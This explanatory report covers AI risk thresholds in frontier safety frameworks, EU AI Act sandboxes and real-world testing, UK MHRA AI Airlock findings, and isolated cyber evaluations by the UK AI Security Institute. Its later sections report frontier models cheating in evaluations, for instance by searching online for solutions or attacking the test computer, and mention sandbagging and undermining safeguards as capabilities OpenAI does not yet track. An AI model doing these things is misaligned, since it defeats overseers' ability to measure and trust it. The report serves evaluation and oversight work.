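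A living list should drop some categories as a company learns more about the risks. But the company whose model is approaching a threshold also decides whether to keep that threshold. No outside body can veto changes to Anthropic's policy, though its board must approve them and the company publishes a record of them.

A threshold can also exist for a long time without a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities. About sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that it thought might reach the Critical level.

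### What EU law names

Developers can't remove risks from the EU's list. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models and names four systemic risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
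- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A developer that signs the Code must assess all four risks and look for others. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. It then assesses any that could be systemic. This duty addresses risks that a fixed list would miss, but it relies on the developer to find risks that would create more work for it.

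OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets the Code and a Californian law. According to OpenAI, the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers now need both to know what OpenAI tests for.

The AI Act treats specific uses differently from general-purpose models. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and a system on the list generally has to meet duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The list includes emergency patient triage, so the triage supplier has these duties because of what the assistant is for, regardless of test results.

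The Commission can add a use to the annex without a new law, but only if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Every year, it has to consider whether the list needs changing.

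Adding a new area is much slower, because the Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act itself. A companion chatbot for lonely people, for example, might need a new area, since it doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight existing ones. The Commission's first report on whether new areas are needed isn't due until August 2028, and later reports follow every four years.

### Risks that are hard to measure

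According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that can't be measured gets no threshold, even if it meets the other four conditions. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities that don't yet qualify, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine its own safeguards. The company is working on ways to test for these, but until then they don't trigger the fixed responses that tracked capabilities do.

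Of the five risks that experts in the Delphi study rated most severe, three have no threshold of their own at any of the three companies: competition between developers, the concentration of power, and false information. The difficulty of measuring these risks is only part of the reason. A race between companies isn't a property of any one model, so no test of a model could detect it. Saeri and colleagues similarly think the concentration of power is more a matter for competition policy and labour protections than for a developer's safety team.

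One defence of measurable thresholds is that a vague threshold doesn't bind a company, because the company can always say it hasn't been crossed. Anthropic's experience supports this. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out its research threshold had come to depend on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Defenders can also point out that companies still address risks that have no threshold, through usage policies and teams that investigate misuse. But a usage policy governs what customers may do with a model after its release, and doesn't create a point at which the company has to hold the model back.

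Where no single test is enough, an entry can instead become a request for an argument. Since 2024 Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance and towards arguments based on the evidence as a whole. This approach can cover risks like misalignment, which no score captures, but it relies more on the reader's judgement. METR and Anthropic have already interpreted some of the same evidence differently.

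In 2025, Google DeepMind wanted a threshold for manipulation, so it built tests with human participants. Other risks that seem impossible to measure may be measurable too. The hospital could test for overreliance, even though it sounds like a vague worry about culture. Once a month, it could give its nurses 50 simulated patients, five of them with the wrong urgency level, and count how many of the errors the nurses catch.

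## How does a regulatory sandbox for AI work?

The EU AI Act gives the triage assistant's supplier two legal ways to try the assistant on real patients before selling it. The supplier can join a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the trial and advises on the law, or run its own real-world test under conditions listed in the Act. The supplier can test the assistant on old records in its own offices without using either route, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to development work until a product reaches the market or is tried on real people.

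Both routes changed in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744).

### Getting in

A company can apply if it develops an AI system or plans to. The hospital can't apply alone, since it will only use the assistant, but it can join the supplier's application as a partner. The Act requires the European Commission to set the detailed entry criteria in a further regulation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* sets out what that regulation must cover, including the sandbox plan, the exit report and the terms for participants. The article also requires the criteria to be transparent and fair, gives the authority three months to answer an application, and makes entry free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs.

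The Commission consulted on a draft in December 2025. The draft gives small companies priority and lets authorities recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), sent formal comments in March. The Commission had not adopted the regulation by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have done so since. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the rules still have to go before a committee of member states.

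The Omnibus may have added to the delay because it requires the regulation to cover how sandboxes are governed, including the role of data protection authorities. The title of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) still follows the older, shorter list of subjects.

Until the regulation exists, each country has to settle much of the detail itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that companies might choose the less strict sandboxes. The Act gives them more reason to do so, because participation in one country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. The triage supplier could go through a lenient sandbox abroad and use the resulting documents in its own country.

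### The plan and the trial

Once the authority accepts the supplier, the two agree on a sandbox plan that describes the trial's aims, conditions, methods and timetable. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the trial to have a time limit and appropriate safeguards. If the trial involves real patients, the plan must also include the details of that testing, so the supplier no longer needs a separate document.

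Suppose the plan provides for 500 consenting patients over four months, with a nurse checking every proposal. If heart attacks are as common as in the hospital's past cases, only about 20 of these patients would be having one. An assistant that underrates 5% of heart attacks, five times the hospital's limit, would still have a 36% chance of underrating none of those 20. A sensible plan would keep the 1% limit for the test on old records and use the live trial to measure something it can, such as how often the nurse has to change the urgency level.

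Because the assistant handles health records, the data protection authority must help supervise how the trial uses them. The Act also lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing a system in the public interest, in a field such as health care, and anonymous data wouldn't be enough. The data must stay in a separate, protected environment, and the participant must delete it afterwards. For a medical supplier, this permission may be more useful than the advice, since it could help the supplier use the 5,000 past cases.

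During the trial, the authority explains what the law requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If it finds a significant risk, the supplier must reduce it. For example, if the assistant keeps proposing levels that are too low for patients who complain of nausea, the supplier might have it send all of them to a nurse without proposing a level. If no effective fix is possible, the authority can suspend the trial or remove the supplier from the sandbox. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act.

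The authority both advises suppliers and inspects them. These jobs can conflict, and the Act doesn't require separate staff for them. The Act requires the authority to use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", and an official who has spent months helping a supplier may be slow to conclude that the product can't be fixed. But a supplier is more likely to show its problems to an adviser than to an inspector, so the hospital has reason to want both.

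### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the supplier's activities, the results and the lessons learned. The supplier can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

A high-risk system with either document still needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the supplier carries out this check itself. Software that counts as a medical device, as the triage assistant probably would, often needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Notified bodies and the authorities that police the market must take an exit report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent", but they can still find that the assistant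 does not meet the requirements.

A supplier gets more from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised. The law then presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, questions whether sandboxes will attract companies that could use standards and ordinary conformity assessment instead. For now, though, the standards are late, so that alternative is less available than planned under the Act. The Omnibus gives their delay as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act.

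Other people may also learn very little from the exit report. The authority can publish it only if the supplier agrees, and even the Commission needs the supplier's agreement to read it, although the Bundesnetzagentur says that lessons from sandboxes become available to everyone developing AI. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons learned. Another hospital might therefore learn that a triage product had trouble with truncated records without learning which product it was.

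### Fines and lawsuits

If the supplier follows the plan and acts on the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act during the trial. The supplier is protected from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the assistant and gave guidance on how to comply.

The supplier remains liable for any damage the trial causes to other people. If the assistant gives a low urgency level to a patient who then dies in the waiting room, the family can sue just as they could outside the sandbox.

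The protection from fines has limited value for a small company. The Act's maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a small company faces whichever is lower. If the triage supplier has a turnover of €20 million, the sandbox spares it a fine of at most €600,000, while a claim for a serious injury could be much larger. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, so regulators could not yet impose many of these fines on a supplier that enters a sandbox in early 2027.

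### Testing on real people without a sandbox

A supplier that doesn't want to join a sandbox can send its own testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence. A supplier could therefore be testing on patients two months before a sandbox authority would have to answer an application to join.

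The Act attaches stricter conditions in exchange. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's own explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says these guarantees are needed because such testing could affect people. The supplier must register the test in an EU database, with sensitive uses such as policing recorded in a non-public section. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, but the supplier can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

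Patients must consent before they take part. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, they must first receive clear information about the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause them. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the supplier to delete their data. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard whatever the assistant proposes. If a serious incident occurs, the supplier must report it and either fix the problem immediately or stop the test. The supplier does not receive an exit report or protection from fines.

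For tests outside a sandbox, the AI Act's only exception to consent is for some police uses. EU law on medical devices lets researchers obtain consent afterwards in certain emergencies, but the AI Act has no equivalent, so unconscious patients can't take part in these tests. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the supplier must agree specific safeguards for testing on real people. This gives them more room to design a trial around such patients, but it also makes those patients more dependent on the authority's judgement.

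Previously, only the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency triage, could be tested this way. The Omnibus extended the route to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). Those laws still apply, so the maker of a system that reads X-rays may also need approval for a clinical study.

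A separate new article covers real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and trains. Each country can decide whether to allow these tests and must first notify the Commission of its rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps most of the conditions for other tests, including consent and the six-month limit. It leaves out the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because nobody can undo a car's decision to brake. The omission makes sense for cars, but it removes a safeguard where a wrong decision may be fatal within a second. The new testing and sandbox provisions start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

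### A later deadline and a sandbox in Brussels

Each EU member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. In May, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027, only one of the 27 had done so, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). A country can also meet the requirement by sharing a sandbox with others, provided its own companies get equivalent access.

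The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties longer than the sandboxes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and the duties for listed uses would have started on the same day, leaving companies no time to prepare in a sandbox. Companies now have four months for listed uses and a year for regulated products such as medical devices. Four months is still tight, because a company that applies on the day its national sandbox opens may wait three months for an answer and then have one month to run a trial.

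The Omnibus also allows, but doesn't oblige, the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU. It would take two kinds of system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or corporate group, that developed the model
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine

Exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. If the triage supplier builds its assistant on another company's model, the assistant belongs in a national sandbox. If the model's developer sold a triage assistant itself, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but national authorities would do so if it were a medical device.

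The AI Office's sandbox is for companies that develop their own general-purpose models or run search engines with tens of millions of users. Small companies get priority, but this rule may apply to very few applicants, since few small companies develop such models and none run search engines that large.

### Supervising compliance or waiving the rules

Regulators use the word "sandbox" for programmes that apply the law in different ways. Ranchordas, in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, distinguishes between waiving rules, guiding companies towards compliance, and adjusting enforcement. The AI Act's sandbox mostly guides companies, but it also adjusts enforcement to some extent by protecting them from fines. The triage supplier still has to meet the Act's requirements.

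The EU is more open to exemptions elsewhere. On 4 December 2026, its member states agreed a recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the recommendation, countries should also set clear terms on who can take part and who is liable, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm.

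The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't change the AI Act. The Commission proposed it for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. It could still matter for AI products held up by other national rules. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

American sandboxes for AI rely much more on exemptions. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets the state's AI office sign an agreement with a company that limits who may use the product and where, requires safeguards, and softens enforcement, for example by giving the company time to correct a violation before any penalty or by lowering the fine. Texas went further in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. While a company tests its product,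 the state can't punish it for breaking a law that the programme has waived. The Act's own prohibitions, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, can't be waived.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would do something similar with federal rules. Companies would apply through the White House's science and technology office, which would pass each request to the agency responsible for the rule and could overturn a refusal on appeal.

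| Scheme | Time limit | Legal relief |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Set in the plan | No AI Act fines if the company follows the plan and guidance |
| EU real-world testing | 6 months, plus 6 | None |
| Utah | 12 months, plus 12 | Softer enforcement, as agreed with the state |
| Texas | 36 months, with extensions for good cause | No state penalties under waived laws |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Waived or modified federal rules |

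Suppose a law says that only a licensed nurse may assign an urgency level. In the EU sandbox, the supplier would have to keep a nurse in charge of that decision. Under a waiver, the assistant could assign the level alone. The main objection to waivers is that patients would lose a protection without having agreed to it. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused the SANDBOX Act of treating Americans as test subjects. Critics also objected to giving the White House a say over agencies that know more about the dangers.

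Cruz responds that companies in a sandbox would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. Applicants would have to explain how they would deal with risks to health and consumers, and the agreement would require them to follow through. Supporters also argue that many rules predate AI and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to safety.

Cruz is right about the laws that stay in force, but the critics are worried about the ones that are waived. Waiving a rule that requires a signature on paper doesn't harm patients, while waiving the nurse rule might lead to a death. It might also save lives if the hospital has so few nurses that people wait six hours to see one. The case for a particular waiver depends on what the rule was protecting and on what replaces it. Texas asks applicants to assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety and to plan for any harm, which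 is a reasonable start. But it doesn't require the consent of each affected person, which the EU generally requires for real-world tests outside a sandbox. Sponsors could answer much of the objection by adding that requirement wherever the people affected are able to consent.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

A sandbox plan works for the triage assistant because the supplier can say what the assistant is for. The authority knows who will use the assistant, which patients it will affect and which mistakes would be serious, so the authority can choose safeguards and recognise a failure.

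The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because people use the same model to write code, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. A successful trial with 500 students would provide little evidence about what happens when patients use the model, and even less about what happens when someone tries to write malware with it. People who want to misuse a model are unlikely to sign up for a supervised trial, and nobody would have asked the victims of a cyberattack for their consent.

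The AI Act reflects this difference. Its sandboxes are for AI systems, finished products such as the triage assistant or a chatbot, while developers of the underlying models have separate duties. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, reduce risks that could affect the whole EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. They can do most of this testing without involving the public.

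The AI Office's sandbox could narrow the gap a little, because a model's developer could bring in a product with a defined use, such as a maths tutor for 14-year-olds. The authority could check whether the tutor gives wrong answers or keeps children talking late at night. It might also notice weaknesses in the underlying model that affect other products. But the exit report would describe the maths tutor, and the developer might replace its model the following month.

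## What have AI sandboxes found so far?

The most detailed results come from the AI Airlock, run since spring 2024 by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The MHRA uses the Airlock to find out where the law on medical devices fits AI badly, not to decide whether a product complies with the law.

Companies in the Airlock test their products in workshops, on a computer, or on data from real care. Doctors don't act on the results, so patients face little danger and the programme is fairly quick. For the same reason, the Airlock can't show whether a product helps or harms patients.

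### The Airlock's pilot

The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot ended in March 2025. The agency received 40 applications and chose five companies, four of which finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The fifth, Lenus Health, was developing a tool to predict risk in patients with chronic lung disease. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* says the company withdrew but gives no reason.

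Newton's Tree makes a dashboard that tracks how an AI tool performs after a hospital installs it, including how often staff agree with it. For the pilot, the company had eight people read chest X-rays with AI help, four in Leeds and four in Glasgow. The most striking result was that agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed about the same in Leeds. The Glasgow readers may have begun to accept the AI's suggestions without checking them, a habit known as automation bias.

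The evidence for this is weak. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked normal office hours. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night or early in the morning, so the study can't separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness. A single reader could also account for much of the trend. The readers may also have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case agreeing more often was reasonable. The MHRA nevertheless wrote in its summary that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance", although the company had reviewed only 180 reports and hadn't finished its analysis.

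The method is still useful. The hospital with the triage assistant could track how often its nurses change the proposed urgency level and investigate any decline.

AutoMedica tested a tool that looks up the relevant passage in official guidelines before answering clinicians' questions. On 436 medical questions, an ordinary language model produced 23 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source), while AutoMedica's tool produced none. But a test of this size can easily miss a rare error, which is partly why the MHRA recommended more reporting of faults after launch.

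Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another to grade them. The MHRA worried that this was circular, since both models may miss the same errors. The fourth company, OncoFlow, studied how much of an AI system's reasoning cancer specialists need to see.

The MHRA didn't examine the companies' test data or technical files. It considered this appropriate because it was looking for gaps in the rules, but the pilot's results are therefore the companies' own.

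### A note-taking tool that goes beyond taking notes

For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. Only three went through tests, which took about five months. The developers of the other four discussed their products in workshops with regulators, clinicians and other experts.

One of the three was TORTUS, which British clinicians already use. It transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the medical note, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. TORTUS is a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, so its maker can certify it without an outside assessment. This classification is based on the idea that TORTUS only does paperwork.

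A drafted note can mislead a doctor if it includes something nobody said. In one simulated consultation, TORTUS wrote that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who read the note later might wrongly rule out a lung disease.

To find out how often such things happen, the company split each note into short passages and compared them with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in, according to its account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). A language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If at least one passage could, the company counted the whole note as having drifted outside the product's purpose.

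It also tested two safeguards. The Shell finds unsupported passages and removes or rewrites them. The Context Guardrail screens text clinicians can type into an optional box, and is meant to block instructions such as a request for a diagnosis. The company tried every combination on simulated consultations and then on real ones, without changing the notes clinicians received.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes that drifted | Real notes that drifted |
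|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked well in both settings. The guardrail helped in the simulations, where every consultation included a prompt that testers had designed to change the tool's behaviour, but it had no significant effect on real notes. Clinicians rarely try to manipulate their own note-taking software, and only about 15% of those in the real sample typed anything into the box, so the guardrail usually had nothing to screen. The simulated results alone would have overstated its benefit.

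The 30% in the table, which seems to contradict this, is probably a misprint. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.46 for 30% and 0.49 for 39%, and the company reports 0.49. Another figure is certainly wrong, because the company reports that with both safeguards on, 12% of simulated notes contained one particular type of drift but only 10% contained any drift. The company did all the testing and analysis itself, and these errors suggest that nobody checked the numbers closely before publication.

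A fifth of real notes drifted even with both safeguards on, but only about 1.2% of the passages in an average note were a problem. If a note has 20 passages and each has a 1.2% chance of drifting, the chance that at least one does is 21%. The notes were drafts, and the study didn't measure how many of the mistakes a clinician would catch.

Clinicians may catch fewer errors over time. With both safeguards on, the source material supported 98.9% of the passages in real notes, and people tend to stop checking software that is nearly always right. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) therefore recommends that manufacturers who rely on human review monitor whether that review still works. They could measure how long clinicians spend reviewing each note and how much they edit it.

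Using a language model as the judge is a bigger weakness. The company did so partly because time was short, and the MHRA concluded from another product in the same phase that such a judge isn't enough by itself. The true rates of drift could be higher or lower than the table shows. Comparisons between rows are more reliable, because the same model judged all of them.

Developers already knew that language models make things up, but the test estimated how often this could affect a patient's care. It also revealed a legal problem. British law classifies a medical device by what its maker intends it to do. TORTUS can produce text that influences a diagnosis, even though its maker intends only to save clinicians typing. A tool meant to influence diagnoses could belong in a higher class, where an outside body would have to assess it.

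The company suggests that classifying these tools by intended purpose alone may not be enough. The MHRA still treats intended purpose as the right basis, but recommends new guidance to make clear that a manufacturer must keep its product within that purpose for as long as people use it.

### The other products

In the workshop on Numan's weight-loss coaching chatbot, participants applied the rules inconsistently. When they discussed products in general, they gave weight to disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis", but when they looked at specific examples, they mostly ignored the wording and judged what the product did. They were comfortable with general advice on diet, but thought a chatbot that explained a patient's own blood results was closer to a medical device. They also thought that several features could add up to a medical device even if each was harmless alone. A company that adds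 one feature at a time could therefore turn its product into a medical device without noticing.

Octopath looks for dividing cells in images of tumours. Its developer reported that it found 32% more of these cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. A regulator who treats the pathologists' count as the correct answer will therefore count some of the software's correct detections as mistakes. But Octopath's performance varied noticeably from week to week, so regulators can't assume that the software is right whenever it disagrees with a pathologist.

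NHS England, which runs England's health service, worked on how to update a product without starting its assessment again, a problem that also affects the triage assistant. Its tool summarises a patient's hospital stay. For each kind of change, such as a new prompt or a new underlying model, NHS England set out in advance what the updated tool must achieve. If the updated tool falls short, the change doesn't go ahead. Regulators call this a predetermined change control plan.

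Such a plan would let the triage supplier replace its model without repeating every stage of the rollout, as long as the new model passed the agreed tests. It would work less well if the new model failed in a way that nobody had thought to test for.

### What the MHRA changed

While the MHRA was writing up the second phase, the UK published draft regulations that would give these plans a legal basis. It is hard to know how much the Airlock contributed, because regulators in several countries were already working on the idea. The draft leaves out Class I devices, so it wouldn't cover TORTUS.

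The Airlock has mostly produced advice so far. The pilot led to 40 recommendations and the second phase to 31, many of them for the MHRA to write guidance. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants were very satisfied with how the programme ran. Their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn its findings into clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing should last six to 12 months.

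The Airlock now has funding for three more years. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use, opened a separate programme for mental health products. It is still taking applications, so it has no results yet. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of these chatbots may legally be medical devices and others may not, so the programme will probably face the same question as Numan's workshop, but the users may be in much greater distress.

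### Spain's pilot and the European count

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox from April 2025 to June 2026. It received 44 applications and began with 12 high-risk systems. The companies had training on the AI Act, adapted their systems, and then checked them against the Act's requirements. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that 11 systems finished. It doesn't explain what happened to the twelfth or describe any risks that the pilot found.

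The sandbox mainly produced guidance. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published 16 documents: two introductions to the AI Act, 13 technical guides on subjects such as data governance and cybersecurity, and a checklist tool. Any company can use them, including the 32 applicants that didn't get in. AESIA planned to revise them after the Digital Omnibus, and will need to again as technical standards appear.

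The pilot also influenced Spanish law. In May 2026 the government approved a bill that would allow more AI sandboxes and require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in each one. These authorities could notice problems that product inspectors might miss, such as a hiring system that rejects older applicants.

It is surprisingly difficult to say how many EU countries have a working sandbox. The European Parliamentary Research Service gave a figure of one, Spain, in its 2026 paper, but the count dates from August 2025. Five more countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 hadn't announced any plans. (These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing.)

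The answer depends on what counts as a sandbox. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. Germany has also completed a pilot, covered in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), but it was a simulation.

In May 2026 The Regulatory Review still counted only one working AI sandbox in the EU. Spain then closed its pilot on 12 June, and AESIA has announced plans for new rounds. We found no later count. The EU may now have no working sandbox, unless another country has opened one since or Denmark's is counted.

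### Finance and Singapore

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, now has two AI programmes. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for experiments, while its live testing programme supports firms trying AI in real markets. The public information about both mostly covers who takes part and what help they receive, and includes little about risk.

Hong Kong's sandbox for AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of actions for a user, has 36 use cases. This is the figure most often cited about the sandbox, and it shows that companies want to take part. A regulator elsewhere would learn more from a description of a single failure, such as an agent moving money to the wrong account.

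Singapore's assurance pilots have been more informative. In 2025 they paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers often had to create their own test data because nothing suitable existed. They also found it useful to check a system's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. If the triage assistant gives the wrong urgency level, for example, a tester would want to know whether it misunderstood the patient or summarised the symptoms correctly and then ranked them badly. The chatbot that leaked confidential information only in Mandarin also came from a Singaporean pilot, and that failure is specific enough for other companies to test for immediately.

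### Money raised and harm avoided

Supporters of AI sandboxes often point to finance, where the evidence is older. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that successfully completed testing in the FCA's original sandbox received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. The sandbox also cut the average time to authorise a firm by 40%.

Neither figure measures safety. Investors may put money into a product that later harms its customers, and faster authorisation is good for the public only if the regulator still catches dangerous applications. Studies of financial sandboxes also look at whether firms survive, but a firm can survive for years while selling a harmful product.

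The investment figure isn't a fair measure of commercial success either. The FCA turned away about two thirds of its early applicants, and the comparison also leaves out firms that entered but didn't complete their tests. Even without the sandbox, the remaining firms would probably have attracted more money than their peers.

AI sandboxes select their participants in similar ways. For its pilot, the MHRA favoured companies that already had the data and hospital access they needed for testing. This was sensible for a short programme, but such companies are likely to be better organised than most. A company that suspects its product is unsafe can choose not to apply. A regulator that needs volunteers for the next round also has a reason not to embarrass the companies in the current one.

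The Airlock has handled this last problem better than Spain. It publishes long reports on each product, and TORTUS's maker reported that one of its safeguards made no significant difference in real use. But companies still write the reports about their own products.

Seven products are far too few for the MHRA to measure the Airlock's effect on safety by choosing at random among suitable applicants and comparing the products that got in with those that didn't. If 10% of similar products normally caused a serious incident within two years, and the Airlock prevented every one of them, a comparison group of seven would still have a 48% chance of having no incidents, which would make the two groups look identical. Comparing something more common, such as the share of errors on a hidden test before and after the programme, would be more realistic.

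What regulators learn is the main product of sandboxes and the best argument for them. The MHRA can't judge the whole market from seven products, but it can find a gap in a rule without a representative sample. One note-taking tool is enough to show that software can drift outside its legal purpose without its maker changing anything, and this applies to every similar tool a hospital might buy. One company in the pilot also complained that regulators usually just paraphrase the law in their guidance, and it valued working through the unclear parts with them.

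This argument is convincing, but regulators have only partly met the standard it sets. If the purpose of a sandbox is learning, it succeeds when it leads to better rules or guidance. Spain has published guidance that anyone can use, but it hasn't shown which parts came from testing real systems and which its experts could have written without those tests. The MHRA has shown in detail what it learned, but much of the guidance it recommended is still to come.

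Regulators could make it much easier to judge what they have learned. Spain's officials improved their technical guides while the sandbox was running, so they presumably have earlier drafts. They could publish the changes and note which system prompted each one, without naming the company.

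## What can tests in isolated environments show about a frontier model?

Nobody can test whether a model can break into a company's network the way a hospital can try a triage assistant on a few hundred consenting patients. Developers and governments instead test abilities like this on computers they have tried to isolate from outside networks. These isolated tests give good evidence that a model has an ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one. In 2026, some models attacked real companies while the testers believed the targets were simulated.

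### How AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published one of the clearest examples. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how well Anthropic's new model could carry out cyberattacks in April 2026.

AISI set two kinds of task. A capture-the-flag challenge tests a narrow skill by having the model break into a system and find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network, an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

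A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. On its ranges, AISI starts the model inside the network, as if an earlier attack had already given it access.

Testers have to try to get the most out of a model, because a determined criminal would. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) on each of ten attempts at the range. In its cyber tests, AISI also normally switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, according to its *Incident Report*.

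AISI runs the models on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to keep them separate from its other systems. Until the summer of 2026, its cyber tests normally still gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it too.

A correct flag is easy to check but doesn't prove that the model solved the task, so AISI also needs a log of what the model writes and does for grading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat, for instance by looking for solutions online or attacking the computer that ran the test. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads logs by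 hand before it publishes a result. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has built a tool that searches old test logs for cheating.

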